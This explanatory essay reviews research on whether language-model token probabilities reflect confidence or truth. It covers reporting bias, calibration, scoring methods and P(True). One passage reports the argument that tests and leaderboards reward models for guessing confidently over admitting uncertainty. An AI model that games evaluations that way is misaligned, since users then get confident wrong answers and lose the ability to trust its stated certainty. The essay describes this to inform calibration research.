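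This can happen even if nobody wrote anything false. The green bananas in those books may all have been green, but writers mention a banana's colour when it is unusual because readers already assume yellow. Paik and colleagues asked people to rate the colours of 521 common objects and compared the ratings with the books. Writers put a colour before an object's name about 6% of the time for objects with one typical colour and about 20% of the time for objects that could be any colour. For objects with one typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in the books was the typical one only 43.9% of the time. The small language models of the day did no better, with 40.4% for GPT-2 and 42.9% for RoBERTa.

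Larger models did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples and a sentence to complete, such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The largest GPT-3 was right for 82.3% of the objects with one typical colour, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was right for 80.8%. Over all 521 objects, the correlation between PaLM's probabilities and human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion. The correlation with the counts from books fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

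Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "most" may matter, since writers may seldom use it with an unusual colour. If so, a large model can use context that counts of word pairs ignore, correctly giving "green" a high probability in a story about a banana and "yellow" a high probability in a general statement about bananas.

Context can't supply information that people rarely write down. Kamath and colleagues studied models that match text to images, whose training captions rarely describe where things are, how many there are or what is missing. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion, describe a spatial relation. On tests of space, time, counting and negation, open-source models scored an average of 54 percentage points lower than people, and neither larger models nor more data closed the gap. Giving caption writers better instructions did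 help. The result may not carry over to models trained on text alone, but it shows that scale does not remove every kind of reporting bias.

A false sentence can also be probable because the text a model learns from repeats people's false beliefs. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers the question of the Earth's shape in proportions based on a 2022 survey of American adults: 80% round, 10% flat and 10% unsure. One user in ten would then get a confident statement that the Earth is flat. They object that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not be 10% unsure merely because 10% of people are wrong. Ordinary text also does not measure people's beliefs accurately, because some groups write far more than others.

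### Three answers about a biased coin

Wagner and Abend build a general argument from such cases in a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They separate three tasks that can all produce a probability for the same word. Distribution estimation means matching how often each output occurs in the data. Response prediction means giving one output for each input and being right as often as possible. Estimating event probabilities means working out how likely events are in the world, which may differ from how often people write about them.

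Wagner and Abend's biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses might mention heads 75% of the time. I made up the 75% for illustration, though Wagner and Abend do note that language models generally lean towards heads.

| Task | Ideal result for heads |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about a toss | "heads" with probability 0.75 |
| Guess an unseen toss | "heads" with probability 1 |
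| Estimate how the coin behaves | a written answer of "60%" |

The value of 1 follows from the arithmetic of guessing. A model that guesses heads with probability $q$ is right with probability

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This increases all the way to $q = 1$. A model that guesses heads 60% of the time, matching the coin, is right 52% of the time, while one that always guesses heads is right 60% of the time. Unlike a reward for correct guesses, the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining discourages overstating the probability of heads. If the text reports tosses of this coin faithfully, the average penalty is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67, and it rises to 1.85 at $q = 0.99$ because of the tosses that land tails.

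Tests and leaderboards can create the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

The penalty for moving away from its earlier distribution keeps a reward-trained model from always guessing heads. Suppose the model starts at 0.6 for heads, gets one point for each correct guess, and loses 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, which gives heads a probability of 0.92, still far above 0.6.

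Even without reward training, a model that only imitates text will put nearly all its probability on heads if the text asks someone to predict the toss and the people who write such texts usually name the likelier side. The wording of a prompt can therefore move a base model from estimating the probability of heads to guessing the outcome.

#### The charge of a category error

Suppose that a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 30% chance of being right. To be right as often as possible, the model should give that date every time, which makes its probability of generating the date 1. A calibration study that treats this probability as confidence would find the model overconfident by 70 percentage points. This is the category error that Wagner and Abend object to. The probability of 1 reflects the model's choice of answer, not an estimate of whether that answer is right. The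 model could express its doubt by adding "but I'm not sure" after the date.

They also work out when the two kinds of probability do coincide. Their analysis imagines a writer who has not seen the outcome and has to predict it, with only one way of wording each outcome. Two conditions must hold together:

- **Correct belief:** the writer's estimate equals the probability of the event.
- **Faithful reporting:** the writer names each outcome as often as that estimate implies, instead of always naming the likeliest one.

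Word frequencies can differ from writers' beliefs when some writers don't name outcomes in proportion to those beliefs. If all the writers correctly believe that a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads, but 70% always name the likelier side and 30% name sides in proportion to their belief, "heads" appears with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If the writers instead saw the toss and always say how the coin landed, "heads" appears as often as the coin lands heads.

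Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants event probabilities should ask the model to write them out. In the conference abstract they call this the "only theoretically sound method", but in the full paper they make an exception for separately trained probability estimators. How good the written probabilities are is an empirical question, and Wagner and Abend concede that they are often poorly calibrated.

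Wagner and Abend's argument explains why good guessing and calibrated token probabilities can conflict, but it gives less support to the idea that real models are overconfident *because* they guess well. They count the overconfidence found in earlier studies as evidence for their framework, but a model that simply had poor estimates of its own knowledge would produce the same finding. An ideal guesser would also give every answer a probability of 1, so its probabilities could not rank right answers above wrong ones. To the extent that a real model's probabilities do rank them, the model is not an ideal guesser, and its probabilities contain usable information about correctness, even if nobody trained the model to provide it.

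### Coins, dice and marbles

Games of chance offer a direct comparison, because the right probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten requests, such as to flip a coin, roll a die or pick a playing card. Each request came in a plain version and in one that specified a fair or random choice, and told the model to reply only with the result. The researchers drew five replies to each version and averaged the token probabilities. These are some of the results for the versions that specified a fair or random choice:

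| Request | Right probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

Both models answered "heads" to all ten coin requests and "4" to all ten die requests. Every reply was a possible outcome, but none of the distributions matched the correct one. Asking for a fair die only lowered GPT-4.1's probability for its answer from 0.96 to 0.924. Both models could state the correct odds in conversation, so being able to state the odds evidently doesn't ensure that a model will follow them when asked to imitate a die.

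The samples were small, and some of the figures should be read with caution. Toney-Wails and Wails describe GPT-4.1's result for dates as nearly perfect because 0.028 is only about 0.02 from the right value, but it is also ten times too high. DeepSeek's average probability for its die rolls was 0.3 in the plain version and 0.593 in the fair one. If those probabilities had produced its replies, the chance of ten fours in a row would have been at most 0.0002, so the recorded numbers were probably not the ones that produced its answers.

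With a fair coin, every way of guessing is right half the time, so a reward for accuracy does not favor heads. Optimal guessing therefore does not explain the preference for heads, which must come from somewhere else, such as patterns in the training text or a side effect of later training.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, ran a larger study in which the prompt itself contained the odds. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is just over 50%. Red is still the best guess, since it is slightly more likely. But the smaller GPT-4o mini often chose whichever colour the prompt mentioned first, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose the second, which makes for bad guesses as well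 as bad estimates.

Lovering and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On the marble questions, the base models gave the two colours only 0.30 to 0.54 of their total probability. Instruction tuning raised that share for every model, but also put too much of the probability on one of the options.

These experiments show that token probabilities can be very poor estimates of event probabilities, even when the model has the information to work out the event probabilities. They are much weaker evidence about confidence in factual answers. The uncertainty in a coin toss is aleatoric, and an imaginary toss has no outcome for the model to know. A probability of 0.999 for "heads" could reasonably be the model's correct confidence that "heads" is an acceptable reply to "Flip a coin".

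### Why predicting text can require knowing the facts

Factual questions differ from coin tosses because the person who writes the answer often knows it. Suppose a model has to predict the answers on a quiz site whose writers are always right. When the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the writer knows the answer and only the model is uncertain. The model's expected penalty is lowest if it gives "Canberra" the probability that the writer will write it, given everything the model has learned. Because the writers are always right, this is also the model's probability that Canberra is the capital, so its uncertainty about the next word is epistemic uncertainty about the claim.

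The argument survives a few mistakes by the writers. For an answer $a$ and possible truths $t$,

$$p(a) = \sum_t p(\text{writer gives } a \mid t)\, p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of $t$ on the model's information. Suppose that this information supports Canberra at 0.7 and Sydney at 0.3, and that writers name the right city 95% of the time and the other one otherwise. The ideal probability for "Canberra" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, very close to 0.7.

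Under the same formula, a model that is certain Canberra is Australia's capital should also give "Canberra" a probability of 0.68 if 32% of the writers it has to predict believe the capital is Sydney. The argument fails here because the same token probability can reflect either the model's own lack of knowledge or its knowledge that some writers are mistaken. Interpreting the probability requires knowing how reliable the imitated writers are.

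In Wagner and Abend's framework, token probabilities can track truth when the writers of the training text are informed and honest, like someone who saw the coin land and says so. They think that training text is seldom like this outside toy settings. A defender of token probabilities can reply that not all of the training text has to be reliable, because the model's probabilities depend on context, and a quiz format or a few correct worked examples can indicate that a reliable answer comes next. This account fits the large models that completed "most bananas" with the right colour and the evidence that base models are often well calibrated on exam-style questions.

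*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests what happens when true and false answers are equally common in the same format. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share.

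When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, the share was 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In a differently designed model with 3.08 billion parameters, the shares were 56.6% and 49.3%. Even with four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution's share in the smaller model was 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected if shares matched frequencies.

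A likely explanation is that a model can learn a consistent false rule as easily as the true one but cannot predict which random error will come next. The pattern has at least one exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the correct solution with 55.6%. The models were small and trained mainly on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

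Even so, the results limit what we can conclude from the quiz-site argument. Training can partly filter out scattered mistakes by people who mostly know the answer. But if many writers share a misconception, a model that predicts their answers well must give that misconception a high probability.

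## Products, averages and single-token scores as measures of confidence

Training can leave information about facts in a model's token probabilities, but each token has its own probability. Getting a single confidence score for an answer requires choosing which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities. Common methods can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### The scores and their assumptions

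Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the token probabilities of an answer with $n$ tokens, including the end marker.

| Score | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_i p_i$ | Every doubt counts in full, whether about wording or fact |
| Length-normalised probability (geometric mean) | $\bigl(\prod_i p_i\bigr)^{1/n}$ | Uncertainty does not depend on length |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | Confident tokens can make up for a doubtful one |
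| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | If the answer is wrong, it goes wrong at its least certain token |
| First-token probability | $p_1$ | The first token already gives the answer |
| Answer-token probability | any of the first four, over the final answer's tokens only | The text before the final answer is right |

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) lists length-normalised probability, the minimum token probability and perplexity among the standard baselines, and credits length-normalised probability to a 2021 paper by Malinin and Gales. Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability, so a low perplexity means high confidence and the two measures rank answers identically.

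For any answer, the product of the token probabilities is no higher than their minimum, which is no higher than their geometric mean, which is no higher than their arithmetic mean. The same model can therefore look underconfident in a study that uses the product and overconfident in one that uses a mean.

Unlike a sequence probability, a length-normalised probability isn't the chance of generating anything. In the invented example about *The Origin of Species*, "Charles Darwin" had a sequence probability of 0.684 over three tokens and "Alfred Russel Wallace" had 0.02 over four. Length normalisation turns these into 0.88 and 0.38. These scores add up to 1.26, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 1.

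*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes software that used to use the average logprob per token as a confidence score. Its developers dropped this score because the average "is not the probability of any event". The software now adds up the logprobs, including that of an end marker.

Wallace's score rises so much because "Alfred", at 0.021, was the only doubtful token, and three nearly certain tokens follow it. A program can leave out the nearly certain tokens when the possible answers form a known list of labels, which free-form answers don't have. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) proposes scoring only "decision tokens", where more than one label is still possible. If Darwin and Wallace were the only labels, only the first token of each name would be scored.

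### A doubtful date and a settled one

Suppose a model writes two ten-token answers, each stating a date. In answer A, the date has a probability of 0.2 and the other nine tokens have 0.99. In answer B, three tokens, including the first, are free choices of wording with a probability of 0.4 each, and the other seven, including the date, have 0.99.

| Score | A | A with 20 more tokens at 0.99 | B |
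|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.183 | 0.149 | 0.060 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.844 | 0.939 | 0.754 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.911 | 0.964 | 0.813 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| First token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Date token only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

Both averages rank the doubtful answer above the sure one. Adding twenty routine tokens to A raises its length-normalised probability to 0.939, although the model is no more confident in the date.

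The product also ranks A above B because of paraphrase, which lowers B's score: the probabilities of its three wording choices multiply to 0.064. If every alternative wording leads to the same date, adding up their probabilities gives B's claim about 0.93, while A's claim stays at about 0.2. Adding up wordings would not fix the averages in the same way, because averages are not probabilities.

The minimum and the date token give the right order here. The minimum would fail if one of B's free choices had ten equally good options, each with probability 0.1. The date token works only if someone knows which token carries the claim.

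Length normalisation assigns equal confidence to two answers with the same geometric mean token probability, even if one is much longer. With a mean of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.35, and a hundred-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.00003. The longer answer deserves less confidence if each token is another chance to get a fact wrong, but not if the extra tokens are padding or free choices of wording, so neither the product nor the average is right in both cases.

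### Whole solutions and final answers in mathematics

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested several of these scores on mathematical word problems, whose final answers a program can check. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three test sets. For each response, they computed the arithmetic mean and the length-normalised probability over the whole text, including the reasoning, and again over the tokens of the final answer. They did not test the plain product. These are some of the expected calibration errors:

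| Model and test | Accuracy | Whole response, arithmetic mean | Whole response, length-normalised | Final answer, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 |

With the arithmetic mean, using the whole response gave a lower error than using only the final answer in all 15 combinations of model and test. With length normalisation, it did so in 14. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Thinking on the SVAMP test, where the error was 0.033 for the whole response and 0.028 for the final answer.

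For both Qwen models, the calibration error of the final answer almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers (0.042 when 4.2% are wrong and 0.190 when 19% are wrong), as it would if every answer got a score of 1. This is probably because the final answer usually repeats what the reasoning has just worked out, so even a wrong answer is as predictable as "Wallace" after "Alfred Russel".

Ma and colleagues plotted a running average of the token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong solutions start together, then rise for the right ones and fall for the wrong ones. They conclude that the useful signal accumulates from small differences along the whole solution. Occasional very uncertain steps seem to matter too. The geometric mean reacts more strongly to such steps than the arithmetic mean does, and over whole responses it had the lower error in 11 of the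 15 combinations, including all five on GSMHard.

Calibration error does not measure how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones, so these results need some care. On GSM8K, giving every answer a confidence of 0.95 would produce a calibration error of only 0.008 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. Averages may also reflect the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the solution, as Zhou and colleagues found with competition mathematics. The large errors on GSMHard don't show that the models' sequence probabilities are too high, since averaging alone can raise a score far above the probability of generating the answer, as it did for Wallace.

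Ma and colleagues then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve from score to accuracy that never slopes downwards. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, this cut the error of the final answer's arithmetic mean from 0.622 to 0.064. Fifty marked answers were often enough for a large improvement. For the Qwen models, whose raw scores were nearly all close to 1, much of the gain may come from replacing 1 with the model's average accuracy, which doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

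The fitted curves often failed on other tests and models. A curve that Ma and colleagues fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered Llama's error on GSMHard by 0.209, but a curve fitted on GSMHard raised its error on GSM8K by 0.189. A curve fitted to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's error on the same test by 0.458. Token probabilities are less convenient as a measure of confidence if they need a new curve for each model and difficulty level.

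*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, raises the more basic objection that a sequence's probability, normalised or not, cannot by itself separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Ma and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which attempts to separate the two. They kept each response fixed and ran the model over it several times with random parts of the network switched off. At each answer token, they subtracted the average entropy within the runs from the entropy of the distribution averaged across runs. The difference measures disagreement between runs, which is a sign that the model's parameters do not settle the answer.

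Confidence scores based on this disagreement had the lowest calibration error on GSMHard for all five models (0.152 for Llama-3.1-8B, for example). However, the researchers chose the dropout rate separately for each model and test, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. The method also needs about five extra runs per answer.

### The least certain token in a function call

Function calls are short pieces of code that a model writes to make another program do something, such as look up a record or transfer money. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tests how well token probabilities predict whether such a call is right, using eight models and tasks from a public benchmark. With four kinds of task combined, the product of the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.76, the minimum token probability 0.72 and the length-normalised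 probability 0.71. The number of tokens alone reached 0.61.

The scores ranked differently on calibration. The minimum came closest to the true accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.075. The product was underconfident, with an error of 0.147, and the length-normalised probability was the worst and heavily overconfident. This fits the fixed order of the three scores, since the product is never higher than the minimum and the minimum is never higher than the length-normalised probability.

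Averaging does badly here because much of a function call is compulsory syntax. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered questions in ordinary language. In one wrong call, Qwen2.5-7B added a parameter, "year=1882", that the task did not need. Its uncertainty was concentrated in fewer than five tokens, including "year". But it was also uncertain which of two kinds of quotation mark to use, although both mean the same thing in Python, and the product counts that uncertainty in full.

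Ye and colleagues removed the tokens fixed by syntax and kept those that specify a function, a parameter or a value. This reduced the calibration error of the product of token probabilities from 0.147 to 0.091, and that of the minimum probability from 0.075 to 0.053. The product's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the increase was not statistically significant. On the task with several functions and several calls, refusing to run the 30% of calls with the lowest adjusted products raised accuracy from 79% to 86%.

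Mixing tasks hurt the average more than the product. The length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on requests that need one call, 0.72 on requests that need several, and only 0.71 on the two together. The product had 0.77, 0.71 and 0.75 respectively. This is probably because an output with several calls has more chances to go wrong, and dividing by length removes that information.

### Reading only the first token

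In a multiple-choice test, a tester can ask the model for a letter and read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token. This avoids the problems caused by paraphrase and answer length, but it assumes that the model starts with a letter and doesn't change its answer later in the response.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show that studies use the same name for two different first-token scores. One is the raw probability of the chosen label, $P(l^*)$. The other divides by the total probability of all the valid labels:

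$$\frac{P(l^*)}{\sum_{l} P(l)}$$

They compared the two for five models, five test sets and five ways of wording each prompt. The calibration errors differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.05 in over half of the 125 combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B had an error of 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 after division. The gap is large when the model puts most of its probability on tokens that are not labels. Division then gives a more sensible score if the model was just about to start with some other word. But it can inflate the score of a wrong option if the model gave more probability to an answer outside the list, as with "Puddle" and "Bathtub".

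Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked the models to reason before answering, while still grading only the first character. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, fell from 79.6% to 14.2% because the responses opened with words like "The" or "Let". When they searched the same responses for the final letter, accuracy rose to 75.5%. A first-token confidence score would have the same fault, since it would measure the probability of the opening word instead of the answer.

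Even when the first-token probabilities favour one letter, the model may choose another in its written response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the highest-scoring letter with the written choice. On MMLU, the two differed for 51.4% of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers and 9.0% of Mixtral's. Llama's written answers were right 41.0% of the time, and its first-token choices were right 34.9% of the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were generally more accurate than first-token choices on MMLU.

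Refusals and conversational openings caused some of the mismatches, and the prompt caused others. When Wang and colleagues gave survey questions to Llama 2 70B Chat with a sample answer of "C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time, though the written answers were spread more evenly. All of these chat models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones, so newer tests are needed to show how large the problem is today. Mismatches are easy to check for by reading the response as well as the first token.

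### When length stands in for confidence

Translation is a good test of length bias because the source sentence largely determines the output's length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty and quality as functions of output length. For Llama 3.1 8B's translations from German to English, uncertainty based on the product of token probabilities rose with length (slope 0.445 on their rescaled axis), while perplexity fell (slope −0.076). Two of three automatic quality measures had no significant trend, and the third had a slight one.

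At least in translation, then, the usual correction of averaging over tokens replaces a bias against long outputs with a smaller bias in their favour. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a stronger case from tests of grammar. After the early stages of training, a singular verb made of two tokens always had a higher average logprob than its one-token plural, so averaging made the number of tokens decide the result.

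An average can rank answers backwards, tending to give wrong answers more confident scores than correct ones. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), perplexity did this on two of four tasks with Llama-2-13B-Chat, where its AUROCs were 0.35 and 0.25. On the other two tasks, its AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.59.

Vashurin and colleagues propose predicting each score from length alone and subtracting the prediction. The remainder measures how uncertain an output is for its length. Outside translation, length can itself indicate quality. Longer solutions to GSM8K problems were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps, while longer summaries were slightly better. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use graded examples to estimate how quality changes with length, then add that trend back into the score.

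They measured the benefit as a share of the quality improvement that a perfect ranking would bring by discarding the worst outputs first. On one translation measure, the correction raised this share by 0.09 for the product and 0.05 for perplexity. On GSM8K, it added 0.09 for perplexity and nothing for the product. The product's bias against long answers had evidently helped on those problems, and perplexity's length normalisation had removed it.

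The product is still awkward for very long responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested a model whose responses averaged 1,740 tokens. At a typical token probability of 0.97, a response of that length has a sequence probability of about 10⁻²³. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, although normalisation changed its results only slightly.

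#### Graders with the same bias

Length can also distort the tests that compare these scores. Researchers often grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "1859", the reply "Charles Darwin published it in 1859" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. Its ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.29, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the correct answer is marked wrong. The reply's length also lowers its sequence probability, so the confidence score appears to have predicted an error even though the answer is correct.

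Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how such grading mistakes affect AUROC. Random mistakes pull every result towards 0.5 but don't change the order of the results. If the grader is right about 90% of the answers it passes and 90% of those it fails, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true 0.70 as 0.66. But mistakes that depend on something that also affects the confidence score can reverse the order.

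They then ran eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, changing only the grader. Answer length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when another language model judged the answers. The rankings of sequence probability and perplexity also changed greatly. The model judges' results are more trustworthy, because they agreed best with people who marked 450 of the answers.

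This makes older comparisons hard to use. In a study that graded answers by word overlap, the product may have scored better because the answers varied in length. Averages also have length biases, so this problem is not a reason to prefer them.

### The case for the single most likely answer

Researchers often use the sequence probability of a model's greedy answer as a simple baseline. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that it is a sound measure of uncertainty in its own right. They start from proper scoring rules, which penalize predictions so that the average penalty is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. The average penalty a model would receive on outcomes drawn from its own distribution is a measure of its uncertainty.

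With the logarithmic penalty, this average is the entropy. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one penalty instead, which is 0 if the outcome is the model's most likely string, $s^*$, and 1 otherwise. The average penalty is then

$$1 - p(s^* \mid x)$$

or the chance that a fresh sample would differ from the most likely answer. Taking a logarithm gives a score that ranks answers in the same order.

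The probability of the most likely string is easier to estimate than entropy, which depends on the whole distribution, including rare strings that a small sample will miss. Estimating this probability only requires finding one string whose probability is close to it. If such strings have a total probability of 0.3, nine samples will include at least one of them 96% of the time. Greedy decoding usually finds one without sampling. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on artificial distributions small enough to list in full. Greedy decoding came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates varied widely.

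Their experiments used six models, three question sets, and answers written as either short phrases or full sentences. This table averages their AUROCs over the models. The last column is for a version of semantic entropy, the best of five methods that draw ten samples.

| Answers and grader | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | Best sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
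| Short phrases, model judge | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, model judge | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Overall, the sequence probability averaged 0.721 and the best sampling method 0.707. Santilli and colleagues' warning applies to the first row, where the lead is about 0.02. With a model as judge, the lead falls to about 0.01. The sequence probability had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 comparisons, but in none of the three for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest instruction-tuned model, so the lead may not carry over to stronger chat models.

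Length normalisation made the score worse in all 18 comparisons, by a little for short phrases and by a lot for sentences. Aichberger and colleagues say this is because most tokens are nearly certain and averaging dilutes the few informative ones, as in the worked example.

The paraphrase argument still applies to this derivation because its outcomes are strings. The invented model that gave 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It's Paris" therefore gets an uncertainty of 0.5. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores meaning, and they define a counterpart that uses the most likely meaning. The counterpart would give an uncertainty of 0.1 here, but estimating it takes several samples, which removes the computational advantage.

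They also call the quantity aleatoric, meaning that it measures the randomness of a given model's output. For a factual question, that randomness can come from gaps in the model's knowledge, so the score may still reflect those gaps. The epistemic part of their theory compares the model with others that the same training data could have produced. They leave this part out because nobody can compute it for a large model.

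Still, sequence probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.72 for short phrases when a model judged the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they reflect only wording. The AUROC fell to 0.62 for full sentences, as expected if paraphrase lowers it, since sentences can be worded in more ways. But the AUROC of the sampling method, which groups answers by meaning, fell just as far, from 0.71 to 0.61, so paraphrase is probably not the whole explanation.

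## Asking the model for "True" and training a classifier head

A sequence probability reflects both a model's confidence in a claim and how likely the model is to word it that way. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tests two ways to measure confidence in the claim alone. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the output of a classifier trained to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, so it describes the model rather than the truth of a particular answer.

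### One token for a whole claim

To compute P(True), an experimenter samples an answer from the model. A new prompt then gives the question, that answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends where the model should choose. The experimenter reads the probabilities of the two options at that point.

Asking the model whether an answer is true avoids the paraphrase argument because a single token represents the whole proposition. When the model generates an answer, the probability of one claim is split among "Charles Darwin", "Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin". If it judges these answers one at a time, each can have a P(True) of 0.97, since the only alternative to "True" is "False". Similarly, if a question has 46 primes as right answers, the model has to divide its probability among them when it generates an answer, but it can give each a P(True) close to 1.

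The probability of an answer is still split between a few wordings, because "True" can also appear as "TRUE" or with a space in front, but these variants are few enough to list. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the variants of "True", does the same for "False", and divides the total for "True" by the sum of the two totals.

When a model judges each answer separately, its judgements can be inconsistent. For example, it can give a P(True) of 0.8 to Darwin and 0.6 to Wallace as the sole author of the same book.

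The truth argument also applies to P(True). "True" is still a prediction about text, and a model that has learned how people mark answers should give it a high probability when the answer is a misconception those people share. Kadavath and colleagues say their question to the model is about accepted truth "according to humans", and acknowledge that their analysis does not separate the truth from what people say.

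Phalod's results fit this concern. He tested five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a score based on length-normalised probability. On TruthfulQA, P(True) improved on that score by less, with 0.667 compared with 0.593. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, P(True) did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, at 0.363. The two tests differ in other ways, so misconceptions may not explain the whole gap. The comparison with length-normalised probability also overstates the advantage of P(True), since the plain product of token probabilities was often a stronger baseline, particularly on TruthfulQA.

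### Examples, comparison samples and model size

Kadavath and colleagues used four Anthropic base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They tested the models on trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage, mathematical word problems and writing Python functions. Without examples from the task, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Typical scores were close to 0.5, and nearly all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong.

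Putting 20 marked examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. Apparently the model could already rank its answers to some extent, and the examples gave it information about how often such answers are right.

Showing the model its own other answers also helped. One example prompt contains a question about who was the third president of the United States, five sampled answers (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington), and a question about whether Monroe is correct. The results improved considerably on tasks with short answers but less on word problems and code, probably because a repeated answer is easy to spot in a list of short answers, while long solutions seldom repeat word for word. Using both aids together gave the lowest Brier score on every task.

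P(True) also improved with model size, as answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may be hard for it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers.

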